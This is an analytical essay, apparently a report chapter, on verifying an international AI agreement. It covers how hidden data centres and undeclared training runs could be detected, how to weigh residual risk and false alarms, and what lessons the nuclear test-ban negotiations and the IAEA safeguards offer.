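Intelligence agencies have the strongest record of finding undeclared sites. They can recruit sources and intercept communications without the permission of the state they are watching. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. For example, it demanded a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium production after receiving intelligence from member states.

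A government can rarely let other countries check its intelligence without exposing the source, and it may overstate what it knows, as American officials did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Spying under the cover of verification also gives the inspected party a reason to restrict honest inspectors.

AI may make human sources both more important and scarcer. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that human agents will matter more because AI will flood the world with disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure. But Baker and colleagues expect AI to do some of the work of developing AI. A secret project would then need fewer engineers, leaving inspectors with fewer potential sources.

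### Why several weak methods can be worth less than they seem

Evidence from different sources can turn a vague suspicion into a strong case. Suppose an American analyst notices large cooling towers beside a small building in a Chinese industrial park. The building could be a factory, and its constant electricity use day and night is consistent with that. Then inspectors find that 12,000 chips are missing from a nearby data centre, and a former contractor says he installed server racks in the building. None of these facts proves a violation, but an innocent explanation has to account for all four.

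Combining methods also helps to remove false alarms. Suppose analysts screen 10,000 Chinese buildings that might each hold 1,000 H100s, and wrongly flag 1% of those that don't, or about 100 buildings. If a second method has the same error rate and its errors are independent of the first's, only about one of those buildings will remain on the list. In practice, both methods could wrongly flag the same building, such as a cold-storage warehouse, which has both prominent cooling equipment and a flat electricity load.

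A long list of suspect sites would take years to inspect. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 challenge inspections per country each year, so visiting 100 suspect buildings in one country would take at least five years. Once the treaty's council calls for an inspection, the host has 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. But the council must agree by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory.

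The same kind of overlap affects the chance of finding a real site. Suppose satellites, chip records and human sources would each find a hidden data centre half the time. If their failures were independent, all three would miss it 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), and at least one would find it 87.5% of the time. Wasil and colleagues compare such a system to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another.

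However, the methods may all miss the same sites. Suppose half of all hidden sites are carelessly hidden, and each of the three methods finds 90% of them. The other half are small and well hidden, and each method finds only 10%. On average, each method still finds half the sites. Together, they find 99.9% of the carelessly hidden sites but only 27% of the well-hidden ones. The overall rate is about 64%, instead of the 87.5% expected if the methods missed sites independently. A competent government would not build carelessly hidden sites, so the figure that matters for treaty verification is closer to 27%.

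Such correlated failures are likely. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that as a site gets smaller, its cooling becomes less distinctive, its power use blends in with its neighbours', and fewer people work there. Tight security can have a similar effect, because the same small, trusted team may control the building, the chip records and the staff. Repeating the search a year later also helps less than it seems to, because a site that escaped the first search is more likely to be hard to find.

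Dependence between detection methods can help inspectors, because avoiding one method can increase the risk of being caught by another. Baker and colleagues point out that a state which hides a data centre from satellites will usually have to spend more and involve more people, any of whom might talk. Whether this outweighs the methods' shared weaknesses depends largely on what intelligence agencies can do, and Koopmanschap and Barten think public information is too limited to estimate that.

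## How much risk of undetected cheating to accept

Inspectors will never be able to rule out every hidden data centre or false declaration, so a government that signs an AI treaty has to decide how much risk of being deceived it can live with. Residual risk is the chance, and the likely harm, of violations that verification would miss or find too late. It depends on four quantities:

- the size of violation that matters
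- the chance that inspectors detect a violation of that size
- the time they take to detect it
- the rate of false alarms, in which they suspect a state that is complying

Inspectors can nearly always catch more violations by acting on weaker evidence, but they will then accuse more honest states, so false alarms belong on the list.

Suppose US officials think there is a 5% chance that China will attempt a large undeclared training run this year, and that monitoring would detect 80% of such attempts. The chance of an undetected run is 5% × 20%, or 1%. If half of the detections come after the run has finished, the chance of a run that is detected too late or never is 5% × (20% + 40%), or 3%. Whether 3% is tolerable depends on how much harm such a run could do.

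### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

The preface to Krass's *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* (1985) calls total certainty "unobtainable" and asks what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. Woolf's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) reports that during the strategic arms talks of the 1970s, the United States called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the danger. Officials graded this confidence on a five-level scale from high to very low, rather than as a percentage, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

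The Reagan administration considered this standard too weak. It believed that the Soviet Union would break rules even when this brought no military advantage, and that the United States would suffer politically if it seemed to tolerate such violations. Its new standard, "effective" verification, required the United States to detect smaller violations too, so that it could at least respond politically. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* adds that the administration gave more emphasis to on-site inspection and judged the verification provisions of two 1970s treaties ineffective.

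A Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia illustrates how the two standards differ. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building one far inland. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, consider this a clear violation of doubtful military importance. The radar was unsuitable for guiding interceptors, so the United States did not need to take military steps to offset it. A verification system that missed the radar could therefore have been adequate without being effective.

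In practice, the two standards differed less than one would expect from the debate over them. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser and negotiator in the Reagan administration, defended the INF Treaty before the Senate in 1988. He said its measures gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for long without the United States seeing some sign of it. Woolf observes that this sounds much like the older standard. Nitze attributed this confidence to the treaty's clear wording as well as its inspections.

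For the agreement to declare large training runs, the choice between adequate and effective verification would decide how much effort goes into catching small breaches. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and a Chinese university trains a weather model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP without declaring it. A system could miss this run and still be adequate, because the run would not change the balance between the two countries. An effective system should find it, so that Washington could complain before small omissions became a habit. Effective verification would therefore need more access, and expose more secrets, to catch violations that do little direct harm.

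### How nuclear inspectors put numbers on the risk

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has gone further than the American standards by setting a figure for each of the four quantities. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. For size, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", which its 2001 safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium this is 8 kilograms.

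The time allowed for detection depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. Unless the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities, it assumes that the state already has the necessary factories, has tested the process, and has built every other part of the bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion (2001) |
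|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

When inspectors plan how many items to measure, they aim for a detection probability of either 90%, which the agency calls high, or 20%, which it calls low. They usually set the probability of a false alarm at 5% or less, to limit the number of discrepancies they have to investigate.

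Even these goals leave gaps. A state that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish the bomb parts about three weeks before the one-month goal expired, although it would still have to assemble the bomb. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the American figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Its member states would have to pay for this, so the choice of figure is political as well as technical.

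The standard has nonetheless lasted. The IAEA's 2022 glossary keeps the same significant quantities and conversion times, though inspectors now also set targets for individual states. Inspectors can plan around a shared number, and critics can say exactly what they would change.

### Why AI has no significant quantity

AI has no agreed equivalent for any of the four figures. Daley's open questions include how large an undeclared training run a treaty would have to detect, with what probability and how quickly. Cankaya asks other experts what scale of secret work would matter, and whether defeating a treaty meant to slow AI down would take several secret training runs.

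A compute threshold marks the size at which a training run becomes subject to the rules. This can be far from the significant quantity, the size at which a violation becomes dangerous. Washington might want China to declare all runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more, to get an overall picture of Chinese development, but fear only secret runs of 10²⁷ FLOP or more. Inspectors would then need a high chance of detecting the larger runs but could accept a lower chance of detecting the smaller ones.

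The methods of Baker and colleagues cover violations that use thousands of chips for months. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 3,000 H100s running for three months would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so these methods are meant for violations of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP or more. That threshold reflects what inspectors might be able to detect and is a poor guide to what is dangerous.

A standard for AI would also have to cover violations spread over many small steps. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity of nuclear material in a short time, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts over a longer period. An AI developer could similarly split its training into smaller runs, and inspectors who checked each run separately might find nothing wrong.

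The IAEA could base its threshold on the physics of a bomb, because 8 kilograms of plutonium can be enough to make one in any country. No comparable calculation gives the number of FLOP at which a model becomes dangerous, so the two governments would have to negotiate a threshold and agree on how to revise it.

### What an alarm tells a government

Even a good detection system can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a state has a 5% chance of cheating in a given year, and the system detects 80% of cheating but raises a false alarm in 5% of the years in which the state complies. In 10,000 such years, the state would cheat in 500 and comply in 9,500, so the system would raise 400 correct alarms and 475 false ones.

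| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State is cheating | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| State is honest | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

After an alarm, the chance that the state is cheating is 400 ÷ 875, or about 46%. After a year without an alarm, it is 100 ÷ 9,125, or about 1%. The system detects most cheating and rarely raises an alarm about an honest state, but just over half of its alarms are false because honest years are much more common than years of cheating.

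Changing the assumptions shows which improvements are worth paying for:

| Chance of cheating beforehand | Detection | False alarms | Chance of cheating after an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 81% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |

Reducing false alarms makes an alarm more convincing. This matters more than better detection to a government that has to persuade allies, or its own parliament, to act on an alarm, because better detection mostly gives more assurance of compliance when there is no alarm.

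The last row shows how much a government's conclusion depends on what it already believed. A suspicious government and a trusting one can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same alarm. Woolf gives an extreme case of trust. In 2002 US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that a new nuclear warhead treaty with Russia needed no detailed verification measures, because neither side had an interest in evading it. A government that puts the chance of cheating near zero gains very little from inspections, but few people in Washington or Beijing would make that assumption about an AI agreement.

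A 46% chance of cheating is too high to ignore but doesn't justify ending a treaty, so the sensible response to an alarm is a second check. If a follow-up inspection has the same error rates as the first system, and its errors are independent, a second alarm raises the chance of cheating to about 93%, while a clean result lowers it to about 15%. This is a strong argument for challenge inspections, but they take time, and inspectors can carry out only a limited number. If a country has 100 declared data centres and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm every month, inspectors will face about 60 false alarms a year, three times the number of challenge inspections allowed by the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

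Cankaya warns that technical evidence does not by itself show whether a problem is fraud or a malfunction. If governments treat every software fault as a deliberate violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya therefore wants engineers to test the verification system before it is used, so that both sides know what its typical false alarms look like and what causes them.

### When cheating stops paying

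Verification also changes how likely a state is to cheat. A paper by two Ohio State University researchers in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979) defined verification as adequate if the chance of timely discovery is high enough "to deter a significant violation". Inspectors can meet this standard without catching every cheat.

Let p be the chance that inspectors detect a violation in time, L the loss that the cheat then suffers, and G what it gains if they don't. Cheating has a negative expected value when:

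p × L > (1 − p) × G

Solving for p gives p > G ÷ (G + L). If the gain is twice the loss, p must exceed two thirds, so an 80% chance of detection would be enough but a 60% chance would not.

| Gain from success, compared with the loss from discovery | Chance of timely detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 33% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice as large | 67% |
| 10 times as large | 91% |
| 100 times as large | 99% |

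A harsher penalty can make up for weaker detection, provided a state considering cheating expects to suffer it. Deterrence also depends on that state's own estimate of the chance of detection, which may be too low if its officials are overconfident or too high if they don't know how good the other side's intelligence is. Some secrecy about detection methods can therefore help to deter cheating.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they reduce the benefit of complying. If a complying state has a 30% chance of being wrongly accused and suffering the same loss as a caught cheater, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating in the example rises from 67% to about 77%.

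Late detection weakens deterrence far more. The formula assumes that a cheat who is caught gains nothing. If inspectors discover the violation only after the cheat has secured its gain, the cheat suffers the loss but keeps the gain, so deterrence requires p × L > G. When the gain is twice the loss, no value of p is high enough. At that ratio, an 80% chance of detection deters cheating if every detection is timely, but not if half of them come too late.

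### A large cluster can finish a run in days

In the 1970s, time was on the inspectors' side. The Mershon Center paper estimated that a new strategic weapon took at least ten years from research to deployment. After the research, the Soviet Union would have to hide four further stages: development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50% chance of noticing each one, the chance that all four would escape was about 6%. (This assumes that a failure to notice one stage does not make it easier to miss the next.)

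A state building a secret data centre must acquire the chips, construct or convert a building, supply power and then train the model, so inspectors have several chances to detect it over many months. But a state that misuses an existing data centre can skip every step except the training.

Inspectors have less time when the cluster is larger. Suppose an alarm sounds two days after an undeclared run begins. Analysts then spend five days checking the records, the host takes one day to open the site to inspectors, and the two governments need a week to agree on a response, for a total of 15 days.

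| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Progress when the governments respond on day 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 days | 5% complete |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 52% complete |
| 100,000 | 3 days | Finished for 12 days |

With 100,000 chips, the training run ends while the analysts are still reading the records. By then the developer may have copied the model to another site. A one-terabyte model can pass through a single 100-gigabit-per-second cable in about 80 seconds, and closing the data centre afterwards would not delete the copy. The developer would still need chips to run the model, so a quick response might limit how widely the model is used.

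The IAEA's one-month goal would be far too slow here. If inspectors visited once every 30 days at unpredictable times, a three-day training run would have only about a 10% chance of being under way when they arrived. They might find traces in the records later, but late detection deters least. Daley concludes that a treaty would need evidence collected continuously, or at least during training, and a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious run.

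Whether a response comes in time also depends on the size of violation that matters. If Washington is worried only about runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, even 100,000 H100s would need about 290 days to finish one, and a response on day 15 would interrupt it at 5% complete. A cap on the speed of clusters has a similar effect.

Time pressure is therefore worst at the largest sites, which are also the easiest to find and to fit with monitoring equipment. A small site is harder to find, but a run there takes longer, so governments may still have months to discover it through human sources and satellites. The two governments could save time by agreeing beforehand that an operator must pause a suspicious run until inspectors have checked it. But with 60 false alarms a year, operators would have to interrupt a lot of lawful work, and might press their governments to drop the rule.

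### The case for near-perfect verification

Nuclear treaties could tolerate some cheating because both sides had so many weapons. Podvig and Woolf note that several agreements limited forces to roughly what the parties would have built anyway, and that the balance may have been robust enough to withstand some violations. Under New START's limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 50 hidden ones would add about 3% to one side's force, too few to let it disarm the other.

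A single secret advanced AI model could give its owner a decisive military or economic lead, or escape its control and cause a global catastrophe. A state that kept to the agreement might then have no chance to recover, so detecting the next violation would not help. Even a 1% chance each year of a successful secret training run adds up to about 18% over 20 years. And if a decisive lead is worth a hundred times what a state would lose by being caught, deterring it requires about a 99% chance of timely detection, and no available method for finding hidden data centres comes close to that.

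This reasoning holds only if a single violation would be decisive or catastrophic and the treaty's rule is strict enough to leave an honest state vulnerable. It also compares an imperfect treaty with a perfect one.

**The alternative to accepting some risk of cheating is having no treaty.** Without an agreement, a rival can openly train any model it likes. A 2009 article in The Foreign Service Journal advised the US government to say openly if effective verification was unattainable, and noted that it could still pursue an agreement it judged to be in the national interest. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives between 2019 and 2021, one speaker argued that the United States could expose and counter violations of the INF Treaty more easily from inside the treaty than without it, and that verification provided valuable information about Russian activities.

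To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Washington rates the expected harm of an open race at 20, the harm under a ban that both sides keep at 0, and the harm of keeping a ban while China secretly breaks it at 100. The ban is better than a race as long as the chance of being deceived is below 20%. If being deceived would be ten times worse, the limit falls to 2%. A ban can therefore be better than a race even with some risk of undetected cheating, but that risk must be close to zero if being deceived would be disastrous enough. The 10% limit in *The Manhattan Trap*'s example follows the same logic.

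An agreement to declare large training runs can be worthwhile even with much weaker verification, because American laboratories would keep working. Suppose the harm without an agreement is 20. If honest declarations reduced it to 15, and deception raised it to 25 because Washington felt safer than it was, the agreement would be worth having as long as the chance of deception was below 50%.

**A government can act on a suspicion without proof.** The Mershon Center paper argued that evidence need not meet a court's standard of proof, and that the United States could respond to an ambiguous sign by asking for an explanation, demanding a correction or warning that it was watching. A 46% chance that China is training a secret model would be enough for Washington to tighten security at its own laboratories and ask for an inspection.

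Verification also limits the size of the violations it fails to catch. If inspectors would notice a training run on 100,000 chips but could miss one on 1,000, a cautious cheat has to use the smaller cluster and wait about 290 days for what the larger one could do in three. Cankaya accepts this result, and asks only that evasion be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter, but nobody has agreed how small that is. False alarms could also start the race that the treaty is meant to prevent, if Washington responds to one by speeding up its own programme and Beijing sees the change and does the same.

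If the main fear is that advanced AI will escape human control, a state that trains it in secret is also putting itself at risk. Suppose the state would gain twice as much from success as it would lose from being caught, but a secret training run has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe ten times as bad for it as being caught. With the loss from being caught set at 1, the expected gain from an undetected run falls from 2 to 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, so the chance of detection needed to deter the state falls from 67% to 44%.

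The shared danger deters only a government that believes in it. The state most tempted to cheat is likely to be the one that thinks the risk is smallest, and it may be wrong. A secret project may also be less safe than an open one, since it has fewer people to check its work and more reason to hurry. The shared danger makes cheating less likely, but it doesn't make a missed violation less harmful. It also doesn't reassure a government that mainly fears its rival will succeed in controlling the system.

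Harack and colleagues expect that governments could adjust the level of certainty quite finely by adding checks or making them more intensive, and could weigh the added certainty against cost, delay and the exposure of secrets. A declaration agreement could begin with modest monitoring of the largest sites, where a secret run would finish fastest. A ban on superintelligence would need a much higher chance of timely detection from its first day.

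## How politics sets the standard of verification

After a government decides how much undetected cheating it can tolerate, it must still persuade others to accept that standard. Generals, legislators and companies at home can demand more proof, and the rival must agree to let in the inspectors who would gather it. Between 1958 and 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to ban all nuclear tests but failed, partly because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year.

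### Three inspections or seven

Nuclear tests in the air or under water are fairly easy to detect from a distance. Underground tests are harder, because their seismic waves resemble those of small earthquakes. Washington and London therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, followed the bargaining through declassified American records:

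| Date | Inspections a year Washington wanted | Inspections a year Moscow offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | None by the end of the year |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | None, for a narrower treaty | None |

The April 1963 figures come from a joint letter that US President John F. Kennedy and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan sent to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev (full text in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1963). The letter shows that the two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number of inspections and expected the rest to follow easily, while Kennedy and Macmillan wanted to agree first on how inspectors would work. Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiators to accept five, but the Soviet side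 would discuss only two or three.

A misunderstanding made things worse. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev thought in December 1962 that he was accepting an American offer of two to four inspections. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted he had mentioned eight to ten.

Khrushchev objected to inspections mainly because of spying, not earthquakes. He told the British ambassador that Western scientists wanted inspections in order to bring in spies, and later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He was partly right about the Americans' motives. Burr and Montford note that President Dwight Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society.

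### Why seismologists could not settle the number

The American figure of 20 inspections a year came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors chose tremors at random, a single secret test would have a 20% chance of being inspected. Seven inspections would cut the chance to 7%, and three to 3%. But if there were only 35 unidentified tremors a year, seven inspections would again give a 20% chance. The right number depended on how many tremors seismologists could not identify and how high a chance of inspection would deter Moscow. Seismologists could address only the first question, and they disagreed on the answer.

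In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed on a design for a worldwide network of about 170 monitoring posts. They expected it to identify 90% of underground events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Richards and Zavales (1996) report in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that estimates of how many of these events would go unidentified each year ranged from 20 (Soviet) to 100 (American). The scientists had data from only one underground nuclear explosion.

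More American underground tests that autumn supplied new data, and the scientists met again in late 1959 to discuss them. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes how the two delegations drew different conclusions from the same explosions. Each proposed a formula for the seismic magnitude M of an explosion of Y kilotons:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

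For a 22-kiloton explosion, the two formulas differ by only 0.1 in magnitude. For one kiloton, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so this gap led to very different estimates of how many earthquakes were at least as strong as a one-kiloton test. The Americans estimated 25,000 a year worldwide, and the Soviet delegation estimated 3,000.

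Much of the difference came from which measurements each side trusted. The Soviet scientists left out readings they considered unreliable, which were those from two stations in California and from every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion. The American statistician John Tukey accused them of distorting the numbers. Barth found that every scientist took his own country's side, although the American delegation included both supporters and opponents of a test ban. He found no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments.

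The US Air Force office that analysed the new data had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Its work was so secret, Burr and Montford explain, that years passed before anyone found the error. By 1962 an American research programme, Project Vela, had shown that fewer tremors than Washington had thought could be mistaken for nuclear tests. Moscow argued that inspections were therefore unnecessary, but Kennedy's advisers still wanted them as a deterrent.

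### The dispute over muffled explosions

A state might also hide a test by decoupling, which means exploding the bomb in a very large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. Albert Latter and other scientists at the RAND Corporation developed the theory in 1958 at the suggestion of Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a test ban. It implied that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like a one-kiloton explosion.

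A panel under the physicist Robert Bacher calculated that hiding a ten-kiloton test underground would take a cavity of about a million cubic metres, equal to a cube 100 metres on each side. Bacher doubted that digging one was practical but reported that the theory had survived severe scrutiny. After a briefing in July 1959, Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests "appeared impossible".

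Both camps used the uncertainty to argue their case. As Daley describes it, opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard the deception would be and the consequences for a state that was caught. Soviet scientists at first refused to discuss the theory, and then one suggested that a cavity might strengthen the signal. Harold Brown, an adviser to the American delegation, wrote that the Soviet scientists accepted the theory in private but denied it in public.

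Hans Bethe defended the theory in Geneva alongside Latter even though he was a prominent supporter of a ban, so it was not just a political invention. In *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky*, James Killian, Eisenhower's former science adviser, proposed settling the matter by telling the Soviet Union everything about the theory and then agreeing on nuclear tests to measure the effect, ideally within two years. By the spring of 1960 the two sides were discussing joint research on detection. Then Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and hopes of an agreement at the Paris summit that May disappeared.

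### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, reported that there was "obviously no use arguing", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. They agreed on a text within days.

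Leaving out underground tests also suited Americans who wanted to keep testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, had argued that the country needed tests in every environment to stay ahead. They accepted the narrower treaty on condition that the White House kept testing underground and improved its monitoring. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests by six countries over the next three decades, or about one a week.

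Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, gives two reasons why states fail to agree on verification, both of which fit the test-ban talks. First, the superpowers usually had each side check the other, which strengthened the temptation to cheat or spy. Second, opponents of arms control made the real difficulties worse to block it.

Evidence from later decades supports Gallagher's second explanation. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) argue in *The politics of verification* that between 1982 and 1990 opponents of a test ban misrepresented uncertainties in American monitoring as a fatal flaw. They say the real obstacle was that several US administrations would not face the question of whether to stop developing new weapons. The Reagan administration eventually said that a full ban was not a priority even if the United States could verify it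 satisfactorily. Still, political motives are hard to separate from honest doubt. The decoupling theory worried even Eisenhower, who personally wanted to end testing.

### Two decades of joint experiments

Seismologists eventually built a shared monitoring system. Rodolfo Console, an Italian seismologist who took part, describes how in *The GSE Story* (2025). After an experts' meeting in 1973, Swedish researchers Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. Sweden proposed a permanent group to study the technical side of verification, to make what the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) calls "at least partial progress".

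The Geneva disarmament conference created the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976. The group had to specify a network of seismic stations, a way to exchange their data and centres to analyse the data. Governments did not ask it to decide whether to ban nuclear tests.

The group ran three worldwide trials. In 1984, stations exchanged basic measurements, such as when a signal arrived and how strong it was. In 1991, they also exchanged full recordings, and centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed them. The third trial began in 1995 and tested a prototype of a single international data centre. The data came mainly from natural earthquakes, so a country could take part without revealing anything about its weapons.

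This work became the basis for the seismic part of the verification system in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, but the end of the Cold War created the political opening for the treaty. Although the system had been tested, neither the United States nor China had ratified the treaty by 2003. Burr and Montford report that George W. Bush had attacked it as unverifiable during his presidential campaign, although monitors could by then detect tests above one kiloton with "high probability". That threshold was lower than the five kilotons the experts of 1958 had aimed for.

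### Daley's loop

Daley thinks that the same problems could reinforce each other in an AI agreement:

1. The inspected state fears that its rival will learn its secrets, so it restricts access.
2. Restricted access leaves doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Politicians, security officials and agencies whose consent the agreement needs use the doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

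He expects advances in AI to speed up the cycle, because better analysis increases the fear of spying and more efficient training makes it easier to argue that the agreed compute threshold is out of date.

The test-ban talks strongly support the first step, since Khrushchev resisted inspectors for this reason. They support the second step less strongly, because doubt can shrink without more access. Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the network that the experts designed in 1958.

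Plenty of evidence shows that opponents use doubt to demand more proof, but governments can resist them. The United States cut its demand from 20 inspections to seven in three years, even as conservative senators called for an ironclad system. This also weakens the case for the fourth step, because Khrushchev went from accepting three inspections to accepting none while the United States was asking for fewer. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union renegotiated the monitoring of two older test treaties, and Van Der Vink and Paine report that this produced new procedures and changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance. History therefore supports most of the separate steps better than it supports a worsening cycle.

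The cycle is still conjecture for AI, because no rival states have negotiated over inspecting data centres. However, the second step could be stronger than it was for nuclear tests. Seismic waves cross borders, so better instruments at home reduced US doubts about Soviet tests. Satellite images can't show what chips are computing, so doubts about a Chinese training run would be much harder to reduce from outside. Daley also treats it as conjecture that monitoring could prove compliance without revealing secrets when used against a determined state.

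### What 31 earlier agreements suggest

If politics sets the standard, the most dangerous weapons won't necessarily have the strictest verification. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tested this idea at Uppsala University by scoring 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The score combines six features:

- the number of verification mechanisms
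- the depth of inspectors' access
- whether inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections happen automatically
- provisions on national technical means, such as satellites
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (US and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons) | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.8 |
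| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty (nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 13.8 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. The treaty on biological weapons, which could kill enormous numbers of people, scores about half as much as an agreement on observation flights. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain the exceptions better than danger does. They attribute the top scores to "political symmetry", meaning both sides had the same incentive and the same ability to demand strict checks. They find weaker verification in agreements among many states, even when the weapons are equally dangerous.

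This would be encouraging for a deal between Washington and Beijing, but the evidence is thin. The scores depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose themselves. They gave the number of mechanisms and the depth of access a weight of 2, automatic inspections and phases covered 1.5, and the remaining features less. Suppose one treaty scores 0.8 for access and 0.2 for independent inspectors, and another scores the reverse. With equal weights, they tie at 0.5. If access counts double, the first treaty scores 0.6 and the second 0.4. Agreements among many states often rely on an independent inspectorate, so the weights may partly explain their lower scores. An online tool lets users try other weights, but it does not show which weights are right.

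The score also doesn't measure symmetry, which Wan and colleagues infer from the history of the treaties. The Iran deal is an awkward case. It has the fourth-highest score, but it involved several world powers, and Iran accepted checks on its nuclear programme that those powers did not accept on theirs. Pressure from stronger states may sometimes produce strict verification too. The score measures what a treaty provides for, which may differ from how much cheating its inspectors would catch.

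Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events to be more feasible for AI than deep access to models and training data. The agreement to declare large training runs begins with a reporting duty, but inspectors would need deeper access to confirm the size of a run.

### Who would have to consent

In the United States, a formal treaty needs approval from two thirds of the Senate. Companies and government agencies would then have to carry it out. Daley lists AI laboratories, cloud providers, chip manufacturers, export-control authorities and intelligence agencies, each with its own secrets and incentives. An agency that runs classified work in a commercial data centre could oppose inspections there even if the company accepted them.

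Kennedy's experience suggests that a president may have to make concessions at home to win consent for an arms control agreement. To reassure the Joint Chiefs and the weapons laboratories, his administration set up a programme to keep facilities ready for renewed atmospheric tests. It lasted until 1993 and cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion. A president who wanted an AI agreement might have to exempt secret government training runs. But China would probably want the same exemption, and both sides could then use it to hide a large run.

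Declarations alone would probably cost chip makers little, because customers could train as many models as before. Tracking every chip would cost more and might reveal the chip makers' customers. A ban with a low threshold could threaten their sales. Daley suggests suspending reciprocal market access after a violation. This would give exporters a strong reason to want both governments to comply, but it could also punish them for another company's breach.

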